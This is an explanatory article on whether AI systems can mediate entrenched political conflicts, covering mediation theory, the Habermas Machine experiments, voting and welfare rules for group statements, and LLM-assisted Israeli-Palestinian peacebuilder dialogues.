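# AI Systems as Mediators in Entrenched Political Conflicts

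## What mediators do and how AI is used in peace talks

In mediation, a third party helps the sides in a dispute reach a settlement, which they remain free to refuse. Governments, the United Nations, regional bodies, private foundations and religious leaders all mediate in wars and long political disputes, and in recent years some of them have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort documents, translate and consult the public. An AI mediator would go further and itself question the parties, carry messages between them or propose terms. Whether such a system could mediate a conflict that has gone on for decades, and whether two hostile sides could both have good reason to trust it, depends first on what mediators do.

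Under the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), a mediator assists the parties only with their agreement, which they may give in stages, hint at through back channels, or withdraw. In arbitration, by contrast, a third party makes a binding decision. The settlement of the Iran hostage crisis involved both mediation and arbitration. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Algerian diplomats carried proposals between the Iranian and American governments, which would not meet. Both governments were free to refuse, but in January 1981 they accepted terms that freed the 52 remaining hostages. The same terms set up a tribunal in The Hague to decide financial claims, and its awards bind both countries.

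Facilitation is harder to distinguish from mediation. In the narrow sense, a facilitator arranges and chairs meetings and keeps people talking, but does not propose terms. Researchers also use the word for the least interventionist style of mediation, so the same conduct can be called either. In practice, the distinction also shifts during talks, because the UN guidance gives mediators wide room to propose procedures, while their room to propose substance varies and can change over time.

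### Messages, proposals and pressure

Zartman and Touval (1985) studied eight cases of international mediation, including Algeria's, and found that mediators play three roles: communicator, formulator and manipulator. Algeria's envoys were communicators for much of their mission, since the parties had no other channel they were willing to use. A formulator drafts the terms of a settlement. In the late 1970s five Western states drafted a plan for Namibia's independence from South Africa, and the UN Security Council adopted it as the basis for a settlement. A manipulator makes agreement more attractive to the parties or refusal less so. At the 1979 talks on Rhodesia, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, signalled to the guerrilla leaders that Britain might settle with their rivals alone.

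These styles produce different results. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, compared them across international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped to end the crisis. Facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards. The study covers acute crises between states, so its findings apply only partly to conflicts that have lasted decades. Still, they suggest that securing an agreement and reducing tension may require different kinds of mediation.

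This division matters for an AI system because carrying messages and formulating terms are largely work with language, while pressure requires leverage, the means of changing what the parties gain or lose by settling. Leverage usually comes from aid, arms or guarantees, which a state can supply but software cannot.

Much of mediators' work fits none of the three labels. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators for *MedAIting with the Mediators* and identified three difficulties: invisible labour, improvisation and leading without authority. In practice, the mediators often departed from their formal training. An AI mediator built from manuals would therefore be based on an account of the job that doesn't fully match how mediators work.

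Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official and involve ministers, envoys or commanders who can commit their side. In track 1.5, officials attend without formally speaking for their governments, usually alongside academics or retired diplomats. Track 2 talks are unofficial, and participants can explore ideas because they cannot commit their side. A process may move from one track to another. The Oslo channel of 1993 began with two Israeli academics meeting officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Norway, and became a government negotiation once Israel sent a senior diplomat.

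*Formal and Quasi Mediators in International Disputes* (1991) distinguishes a mediating service from whoever provides it. Someone who has not been appointed mediator, even a member of one of the opposing sides, may do part of the work. Software can likewise provide a service, such as summarising two positions, long before anyone gives it the role of mediator.

### What makes a conflict entrenched

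An entrenched conflict is a political conflict that has lasted for years, resisted settlement and become part of the parties' identities. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which grew out of roundtables with mediators, officials and technology companies, warns that parties to armed conflict rarely simply weigh costs and benefits. People will fight and die for a cause even when outsiders can see a solution that would benefit everyone. Dialogue Action calls such conflict "emotional and irrational". "Irrational" is probably too strong, because a side may have a sound reason to reject a generous offer if it expects the other side to break the deal.

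Sometimes the parties are divided over facts, such as who shelled a village or how many displaced families would return. Better information can reduce the disagreement if both sides trust its source, so mediators set up joint inquiries and monitoring missions.

Two sides can agree on all the facts and still have a dispute over interests. After the 1967 war, Egypt and Israel both wanted control of the Sinai peninsula, and no inquiry could have settled who should have it. They were able to make a trade because Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel cared most about keeping an army away from its border. The 1979 peace treaty returned the land to Egypt and limited the forces that Egypt could station there. Finding such a trade takes skilled questioning and drafting.

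Fear of a broken promise is a different problem because better terms can only partly solve it. Suppose a rebel movement values continued fighting at 40, a peace deal that the government keeps at 70, and a deal that the government breaks once the rebels have disarmed at 0. The movement gains by signing only if it puts the chance of the government keeping its word above 40/70, or about 57 per cent. If the drafters raise the value of the kept deal to 80, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. But a movement that puts the chance at one in four would need a deal worth more than 160, which no wording can provide. It needs someone to monitor the government or penalise it for cheating, or a sequence in which neither side disarms first.

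Identity complicates mediation. In *Re-Programming Peace*, Mathen and Sharma (2025) describe a Harvard comparison of protracted ethnonational conflicts over more than seventy years. Peace processes lasted when they gave every core party legitimacy, included power-sharing or trust-building measures, and addressed root causes and collective trauma. They also draw on Cuhadar (2020) on people who resist including others in a peace process. Incentives or safeguards can sometimes win over those who fear losing their office or income. Winning over those who see inclusion as a threat to their identity takes much longer and involves cultural as well as institutional change.

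### Language models and reward models

Most of the AI now entering peace work is based on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can read, write and converse. An LLM is first trained to predict the next fragment of a text, a task it repeats an enormous number of times. In learning to do this well, it absorbs a great deal about grammar, facts and the ways people argue. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The trained model can condense a thousand pages of transcripts or draft a ceasefire clause in two languages. It can also write false statements as fluently as true ones. This is a serious defect in a go-between, because a party may have no other source for the other side's position.

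A reward model does a narrower job: it predicts how much a person will approve of a text. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers and record which they prefer, then train the model to give each text a score that fits those choices. In the usual formula only the gap between scores matters:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean even odds. If A scores one point higher, the person should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 per cent. Developers can use the scores to train an LLM, or have the LLM write a dozen drafts and keep the one with the highest score.

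Reward models are attractive for mediation because they predict what people will approve of, and a mediator must also guess what people will accept. But because they predict only approval, they don't show whether a text is true or whether the people who like it will honour it. Their predictions also depend on whose preferences they were trained on, so scores learned from one community may be a poor guide to what its adversary would sign.

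### Helping the mediator, advising a party, mediating

The most common use is AI-assisted mediation, in which people lead and use AI for analysis, translation, drafting or monitoring. In Libya and Yemen, the UN held digital dialogues in which members of the public answered questions online and software sorted thousands of responses. According to Mathen and Sharma, this let mediation teams see how opinion differed by language, ethnicity and gender. They also describe tools that search negotiation transcripts for unnoticed points of agreement or estimate the distance between the parties' positions. Their account is good evidence that mediators use such systems, but much weaker evidence on whether the systems changed any outcome, because it doesn't compare these talks with similar ones that didn't use them.

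The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the Doha Forum held a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts on how far mediators want the use of AI to go. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, reports that participants felt the greatest pressure from complicated sets of actors and fragmented information. Their worries about AI centred on trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. Atalan and colleagues therefore argue for tools that stay under the mediator's control and support the mediator's judgement without replacing it. They would start with a pilot tool for simulating scenarios, and they want AI tests designed specifically for mediation. Their proposed uses include synthesising information, which could help with disputes over facts; exploring scenarios, which could help with bargaining; and monitoring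 signed agreements, which could help with broken promises, though monitoring deters cheating only if somebody acts on the findings.

Others in the field take much the same view. In *AI in peacebuilding and mediation* (2025), written for the Finnish peace organisation CMI, Giovanardi argues that machines cannot replicate the trust on which mediation rests. CMI has itself used AI in consultations with young Yemenis. Michael McQuade of Harvard's Belfer Center, presenting a project on AI in diplomacy in February 2026, spoke of tools to "augment humans" in a fundamentally human process (transcript in Digital Watch, *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, 2026). Their agreement carries some weight because they know the work, but it is a professional judgement, not the result of a trial, and mediators have a stake in whether a machine could do their job.

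An AI system that advises one party has a different duty from a mediator. On 27 November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special representative for investment and economic cooperation, told journalists that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. He said one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments, but that people must always check the output. *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, gives this account and does not mention Ukraine. The connection to the Ukraine talks comes from *У Путіна зізналися, що користуються ШІ для підготовки до переговорів з Україною*, a story by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, which also notes that Dmitriev did not name the models he uses.

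An adviser can properly make that request, because advisers are supposed to favour their clients. If a mediator put the same question to the same model, it would be mediator bias, a preference for one side's terms over the other's. The fault would come from the mediator's role, not the software, and a party shown only the finished draft might be unable to tell which question had produced it.

A chatbot's advice can also favour one approach to peacemaking without anyone asking for it. The non-governmental organisation Conflict Dynamics International built the chatbot Akord.ai on 1,500 documents about Sudan, chiefly to help young Sudanese who want to take part in peacemaking but lack the background. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) found that the chatbot's recommendations reflected the organisation's preferred method, which relies on power-sharing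 and compromise. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese negotiations, objected that rewarding armed groups with a place at the table had helped lead to the war. A party that rejects this method would be unlikely to see the chatbot as neutral, even if it treated both sides equally.

Evidence on AI as the mediator itself comes mainly from experiments and civil society dialogues. In *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, participants rated mediation by GPT, OpenAI's language model, as more effective than mediation by novice humans. The Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind, drafts statements for divided groups to endorse, and Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders have used AI to look for demands they share. As of early December 2026, no government or international organisation appears to have announced official peace talks led by an AI. News coverage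 has been about preparation and training, such as Dmitriev's remarks or the course for conflict mediators in *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026), a newsletter from the Open Knowledge Foundation.

An AI system that helps a mediator can end up mediating. If an overworked envoy forwards an AI-written summary of one side's position without reading it closely, the system has carried the message, regardless of the envoy's mandate. It is therefore more useful to ask who would trust an AI system, for which task, and on what grounds than to ask whether AI can be trusted in peace talks in general. A delegation might reasonably let a system translate a draft but refuse to tell it the lowest offer the delegation would accept. Its opponent might refuse both uses because of who built the system, and the public on either side might reject a text that both delegations liked.

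## Drafting a statement that a divided group will endorse

A mediator acting as formulator has to write one text that people who disagree can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, October 2024) reports experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system that attempts this. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree. The system copies the caucus, a technique in which a mediator meets each party in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept. No human edits the text, so within the experiments the system works as an AI mediator.

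### From private opinions to a joint text

The groups usually had five members, who never spoke to one another. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion on a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16, and the average answer was 65 words long. An LLM read all the opinions and drafted sixteen statements for the group. A smaller reward model then took one member's opinion at a time and predicted how that person would rank the sixteen drafts. The system counted these predicted rankings as ballots and kept the winning statement.

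The system ran this procedure four times to produce four drafts. The group members themselves then ranked the drafts, and the same voting rule picked a winner. Each member wrote a private critique of the winning draft, and the system used the critiques to produce a new set of statements in the same way. The members ranked those too, then chose between the best first draft and the best revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

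### Counting the ballots

Suppose a group of five must choose among statements A, B and C:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | C | B |
| Two | B | C | A |
| One | C | A | B |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and always picks one that beats every rival, if there is one. Here it picks C. C beats A by 3 to 2 because both members who favour B prefer C to A, and it beats B by 3 to 2 because both members who favour A prefer C to B. If only first choices counted, C would drop out with one vote, and A and B would tie on two each. Nobody ranked C last, and a human mediator looking for an acceptable text would probably have picked it too.

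Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of nine, four people rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method follows chains of victories and judges each chain by its weakest link. The chain from A to C through B has no link weaker than 6 votes, while C beats A with only 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also beats B with 6 votes, while B's only chain back to A depends on C's 5 votes against A, so A finishes ahead of B too and wins.

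The method also stops duplicates from splitting the vote. This is useful with an LLM, which may write much the same statement ten times in slightly different words.

But the Schulze method follows majorities, which is a serious weakness in a conflict between two communities. Suppose three of the five members come from the larger community and rank the statements X, M, Y, while the other two rank them Y, M, X. X beats both rivals by 3 to 2, although the smaller community likes it least and M would have been a compromise. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose a proportional veto instead. A bloc can strike out a statement if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives to it, and the smaller the bloc, the larger the share they must prefer. For example, a bloc with 40 per cent of the voters must prefer over 60 per cent of the alternatives.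 The smaller community prefers two of the three statements, or 67 per cent, to X, so it can strike X out. The larger community can strike out Y in the same way, but no bloc can strike out M.

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea with statements and simulated voters generated by ChatGPT, and found that the Schulze method could pick statements that large blocs would veto. The simulation doesn't measure how often this would happen with real people. The strength of the veto also depends on which drafts the LLM writes. If seven drafts in ten resemble X, the smaller community can no longer find 60 per cent of the drafts that it prefers to X. Two hostile parties would therefore have to agree on the drafting model as well as the voting rule. In real talks, either delegation, whatever its size, can refuse a text.

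### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. The mediators received instructions and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The odds of a higher endorsement rating were 1.36 times as great for the machine. Its statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but its lead in endorsement remained after correcting for length. A separate panel of 155 outsiders rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

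This is a modest lead over amateurs, who also had no chance to revise their drafts after criticism. A professional might well have outperformed the system. But the system used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and a current LLM would probably write better drafts.

In the three main rounds of testing, people preferred the statement revised in response to their critiques over the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of their final choices. Since people may like a text more just because they have worked on it, the researchers ran 50 further groups in which some revised drafts ignored the critiques. Members still ranked the drafts that used their critiques higher.

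The groups also became somewhat less divided. Agreement here means the gap between the share of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person crossing over to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. In one round of testing, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their groups did not converge. Human mediators seem to have had much the same effect as the machine when the group preferred their statement. The convergence may therefore be due more to the caucus procedure than to the software.

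Minorities had more influence on the revised group statements than their share of the group. To measure this, the researchers placed opinions and statements on a numerical scale from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how far each camp had pulled the group statement towards itself. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, probably because the first draft leaned towards the majority and so drew criticism from the minority. However, opinions shifted more often towards the majority, whose side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority side grew in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority delegation in a real conflict might welcome its influence over the wording but fear losing supporters.

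In spring 2023 the researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Endorsement was about as high as before. There was some evidence that opinion shifted in a common direction on five of the questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not shift. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler, asked about this at a public event, acknowledged that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

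Brexit is the closest these data come to an entrenched conflict, though it was not an armed one. The result is less damaging than it looks, because a mediator doesn't need to change anyone's mind about who is right. Egypt and Israel made peace without agreeing on that, but they did have to accept terms, which participants in the experiments were never asked to do.

### Whose approval counts

An earlier system from the same laboratory treated approval differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had an LLM write sixteen drafts and a reward model predict each person's reaction. Instead of holding an election, they combined the predicted approval scores with a formula from welfare economics:

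W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n members, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality among them. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian choice. When α is 1, W is the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores multiplied together. As α grows, low scores count for more and, in the limit, only the lowest score matters. This limit is called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

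Suppose four people would score one draft 7 and the fifth would score it 1, while all five would score a second draft 5. The averages are 5.8 and 5, so a utilitarian picks the first draft. The geometric means are about 4.7 and 5, so even a moderate concern for inequality reverses the choice.

When Bakker and colleagues tried the different settings on real groups, the choice of setting did not reliably change average approval or the strongest dissenter's approval. This is probably because of the groups they tested. On about half the questions, everyone in the group was already on the same side, and a draft that pleased most members tended to please the rest. Results should differ more between settings where two communities want opposite things, as in the example above, but nobody has shown this with an actual conflict. Methods that rank statements by support across opposed groups (bridging)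 are motivated by the same concern.

The switch to rankings was partly meant to limit exaggeration. With scores, a member can gain influence by claiming to hate every draft but one, whereas a ranking only puts the drafts in order. Members can still exaggerate in their written opinions and critiques. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by Tessler and others, acknowledges that the Habermas Machine assumes people state their views sincerely, but negotiators routinely overstate their demands. Since critiques gave minorities extra weight, a delegation that knew this would have good reason to exaggerate its objections.

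The essay also reports an ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component and measure how much worse the system performs. The simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings together with the vote, contributed most to endorsement. In the 2022 results, selecting among drafts also helped, but training the LLM on well-rated examples improved agreement about three times as much. The evidence that selection is the decisive step is therefore weaker than the later result alone would suggest.

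The system depends heavily on predicting what each person will accept, which it learned from thousands of ratings by British volunteers. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, notes that this small trained model predicted people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model without that training. Newer LLMs may have closed the gap. If they haven't, a mediator would need similar data from the parties, and few delegations would provide thousands of honest judgements about what they could accept.

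### Strangers with nothing at stake

The participants were strangers who would probably never meet, and they lost nothing if the other side of the argument prevailed. The researchers had also screened the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a negotiator who endorses a text may have to evacuate a town or explain to bereaved families why prisoners are going free.

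Agreement of this kind differs from compromise. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a household choosing dinner. The members have a consensus if they all want meat, but if they want different meats and settle on chicken tonight and beef another day, that is a compromise, because somebody has to wait. In the study, an LLM wrote compromises between opposing views of how safe or welcoming a place was, and 50 people judged a sample of them. The most acceptable ones came from a method that repeatedly scored each draft for its emotional closeness to both views and asked the LLM to even out the scores. However, most of the compromises proposed things like better lighting or volunteer patrols, and the people judging them had nothing to give up.

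The Habermas Machine also handles one question at a time, but many settlements depend on trading one issue for another, as the Sinai bargain did. If five people had been asked only who should own the peninsula, they could have revised their statement many times without getting close to that bargain.

It also matters who endorses the statement. Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik published *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024) in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine. The New World quotes their objection to research that looks only at individuals' behaviour, which is that protecting democracy requires as much attention to institutions, electoral rules and the conduct of elites. Similarly, in peace talks, ordinary citizens on both sides might endorse a statement that one government would refuse to sign because it depends on a coalition partner who would resign over it.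 Public endorsement could still help a leader who wants to settle but fears the voters.

Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who sit alone and send text to a machine are not deliberating, since deliberation builds trust, empathy and respect through the friction of dealing with one another. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect their opponents, so the statements might offer only an illusion of consensus. Tessler has conceded much of this. According to The GovLab, he called the method "minimally deliberative", accepted that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds, and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion.

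There is now some evidence for combining chatbot-guided reflection with group discussion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 small groups, some of which used a chatbot before they met. The chatbot helped each person think through an opinion without steering it. These groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of deliberative quality than those of groups that did no preparation, and 0.27 higher than those of groups that reflected without AI. The gains are fairly small, but they were largest where members disagreed, and people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy towards those who dissented.

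Others want to involve people even less in the discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) objects that participants must keep reading and writing even with a fast AI mediator, so it has AI representatives deliberate for them. Each representative speaks for one person or party, so the group would still need a mediator.

No independent repeat of the comparison with human mediators seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest study is a randomised trial in Finland from spring 2026, which Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* The trial varied whether about 400 university students used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to bring their views together. The students discussed the use of AI in higher education, a very different subject from a war.

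Some critics reject consensus as an aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation need not steer towards agreement. This objection is weighty when the machine is used in a citizens' assembly but weaker in mediation, where the parties have come to reach agreement. The same work reports Palomo Hernández's argument, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that training data, targets and methods of counting all build in a view of what deliberation should achieve. That argument does apply to mediation, since the choice between X and M shows that the voting rule may determine the winner.

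### Does endorsement reward vagueness?

A vague text can win approval from people who understand it differently. Suppose one draft says that displaced families will return "under fair conditions", and another says that 10,000 families will return within two years. Both sides approve the first draft because one takes it to mean that nearly all the families will return and the other that hardly any will. The second draft leaves less room for interpretation and will lose votes on both sides. A system that writes sixteen drafts and keeps the most popular will therefore tend to choose vague ones.

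*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that people with different views agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so selecting by agreement alone may favour bland statements. For this reason, *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its popularity. "The wage should be fair" may win wide support and still score badly on quality. Tessler and others concede in their essay that larger groups might end up with short, bland statements.

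An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random shows a related weakness. Three people considered whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution, save fuel and prevent deaths, while the other two were broadly content with the current limits. The LLM's statement described the current limits as appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement and educating drivers about the effects of speed on fuel and pollution. It included the dissenter's reasons but not the demand for lower limits. A peace agreement drafted this way would acknowledge one side's suffering in the preamble but ignore its claim in the articles.

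Outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, which suggests it had not merely learned to be bland. According to the LessWrong explainer, in a discussion of compulsory voting it proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. Tessler and colleagues also argue that a group statement can record a disagreement fairly, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it. These points answer the concern about blandness well for a citizens' discussion, but a clear account of what people think can still leave open who must do what by when, and nobody tested whether the statements specified this.

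One remedy is to measure how concrete a statement is and count that alongside its support, as the study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders recommends. Another is to write several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system that produces a set of statements for different parts of a group and instructs the LLM to express one clear stance in great detail. This describes a divided public accurately, but the parties to a treaty have to sign the same document. A mediator could also ask each side privately what a draft would oblige it to do next month, and compare the answers.

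### The single text at Camp David

Human mediators have long used a similar cycle of drafting and criticism, known as the single-text procedure. The mediator writes one draft that belongs to neither side and asks both what is wrong with it, instead of asking each to make concessions from its own proposal. Neither side has to concede anything while the draft is changing. At the end, each makes one decision, whether to accept the whole text.

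The best-known case is Camp David in September 1978, when President Jimmy Carter mediated between Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. The two leaders' first meetings went badly, and Carter kept them apart for most of the thirteen days. The Americans carried a text back and forth, revising it in response to objections through some 23 drafts. That the two leaders reached an agreement this way weakens Sætra's objection as it applies to leaders, but doesn't answer it for their peoples, who would have to live with the result.

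The Habermas Machine, like the Camp David talks, uses private critiques and repeated redrafting. But the Camp David text covered many issues at once, so the drafters could offset a loss on one with a gain on another. The critics represented Israel and Egypt, whose governments could carry out what they accepted. Either side could have left the talks, and no majority could outvote them. The American mediators also had leverage.

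Camp David, which produced two documents, also illustrates the problem of vagueness. The document on Egypt and Israel was specific about stages and zones in the Sinai, and the two countries carried it out through the 1979 treaty. The one on the West Bank and Gaza promised the inhabitants "full autonomy" without settling what autonomy meant. It never came into effect, partly because it was vague and partly because the Palestinians had not taken part in the negotiations. The parties might not have agreed on any document without that vagueness, but disputes began almost at once. Carter left believing that Begin had agreed to build no new settlements while the autonomy talks continued, but Begin insisted that he had promised only three months.

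## Finding agreement between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders held a series of online dialogues and used LLMs to turn their answers into shared statements. They tried to give Palestinians as much influence over the text as Israelis, whereas the Camp David negotiators had written about the future of the West Bank and Gaza with no Palestinian delegation present. The peacebuilders came from civil society and could not commit a government, so this was track 2 work.

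*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, by Andrew Konya of Remesh and six co-authors, describes the project to find agreement between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding groups in the region, organised the project, which used software from Remesh, an American company. People ran every stage and used AI to translate, sort and draft, much as they would in AI-assisted mediation, although nobody was negotiating a settlement.

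### Three groups and who went first

Relations between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had become fragile after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed, so the organisers held a separate dialogue with each community before bringing everyone together. The three groups were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinian citizens of Israel, about a fifth of the country's population, had their own group because they may not fully identify with either side, and dividing participants only into Israelis and Palestinians risked marginalising them.

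Whoever went first had to state their values and limits without first seeing any sign of goodwill from the others. The organisers had Israeli Jews go first because of the imbalance of power between the sides. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza went next, then Palestinian citizens of Israel. After each dialogue, a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators discussed the results and prepared the questions for the next one. The organisers had in mind a method from Cold War psychology in which one side makes a small conciliatory move and invites the other to match it.

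### From anonymous answers to joint statements

Each dialogue began with a video call. Participants then opened Remesh, a platform where a moderator asks everyone the same question at once. They answered anonymously, then voted on other people's answers by agreeing or disagreeing with one or choosing between two. In the joint dialogue, Google Translate turned each answer into Hebrew, Arabic and English as it came in. Nobody checked these live translations, and the organisers told participants this so that they would write simply.

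No one could vote on every answer, so the software estimated the missing votes. It treated the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer, and filled each gap using the pattern in the other votes. If two people have voted alike on twenty answers and only one of them has voted on a twenty-first, that person's vote is a reasonable guess at the other's.

The organisers then used bridging to pick out the answers with support in every group, and gave these to OpenAI's GPT-4 models. They used one prompt to list the distinct ideas in the answers and another to write a clear statement of each idea in a similar voice. They had tried several versions of the prompts in Hebrew and Arabic. Native speakers, who didn't know which version had produced which text, always preferred the statements that came from prompts and examples in their own language.

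Language experts compared the LLM's statements with the original answers, and representatives of all sides revised the statements until they considered them fair. Konya and colleagues estimate that the LLM took a few hours to do the kind of drafting that can take months when several sides negotiate the wording. That speed made it practical to run four dialogues in four months.

Finally, participants voted on the statements by rating their agreement with each one and ranking them all. The vote used no AI or estimates, and anyone with the ballots could recompute the result. This is the best feature of the design, because participants who distrusted the LLM, the translation or the American and British technicians could still trust the count.

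The final vote can reveal that the software wrongly marked a statement as common ground, but it cannot restore an idea that the software missed. If the estimates understated Palestinian support for an answer, or the LLM left it off the list of ideas, nobody could have voted for it. Only the human reviewers could have noticed the omission, and their main task was to check the statements they were given.

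### Giving each group equal weight

The organisers expected unequal numbers from the three groups and did not want to turn people away to even them up. Instead, they chose measures that don't depend on the size of each group. The main one was max-min agreement:

a_min(s) = the smallest of a(s, G) across all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. Suppose the three groups have 80, 20 and 20 members:

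| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Other group of 20 | All members pooled | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Y | 75% | 75% | 70% | about 74% | 70% |

X wins the pooled count because 76 of its 96 votes come from the large group. Y wins on max-min agreement, 70 to 40. A mediator would have good reason to prefer Y, since most of one community rejects X.

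The result depends on how the organisers divide participants into groups. Suppose 90 per cent of 80 Israeli Jews, 30 per cent of 20 Palestinian citizens of Israel and 80 per cent of 20 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza agree with a statement. With three groups, its max-min agreement is 30 per cent. If the organisers had counted all Israeli citizens as one group, it would have been 78 per cent, and the score would not have reflected the low agreement among Palestinian citizens. In talks between hostile parties, the two sides could also negotiate over which groups to count.

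Max-min agreement also gives a small group great influence. In a group of 20, each person's vote changes the group's agreement rate by five percentage points, and members who voted against everything could keep every statement from scoring well. This is a drawback in a survey, but it resembles real mediation, where each party can refuse an agreement.

The organisers also compared participants by traits such as age, gender and religiosity. With so many subgroups, one mistaken estimate could eliminate a good statement, so they added a method from Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network formerly called Twitter. Community Notes publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its model predicts each vote, coded as 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement:

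predicted vote = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

The term μ is how readily people in general agree with statements. The term i_p adjusts for person p, who may agree with nearly everything or hardly anything. The last term represents the main division among the voters, where f_p is the person's position on it and f_s is the statement's slant. The person is more likely to agree if f_p and f_s have the same sign, and less likely if the signs differ. The term i_s is the statement's appeal after accounting for its slant. The software finds the values that best fit the votes, with a penalty on large values so that a few votes don't produce extreme estimates.

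For example, suppose μ and i_p are zero, three-quarters of the voters have a position of 1, and the rest have a position of −1. A partisan statement with an i_s of 0.1 and a slant of 0.8 gets a predicted vote of 0.9 from the majority and −0.7 from the minority, or 0.5 on average. A neutral statement with an i_s of 0.4 and no slant gets 0.4 from everyone, so its average is lower even though its i_s is higher. The organisers kept statements with a slant close to 0 and an i_s close to 2, as well as those with high max-min agreement.

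The Community Notes model infers the main division from the votes, so nobody has to name the groups. That is useful when the organisers have guessed the groups wrongly. But the main division among peacebuilders might be between those who want to lobby leaders and those who prefer to work in communities, rather than between nationalities. A statement that both of those groups support might still divide Israelis from Palestinians.

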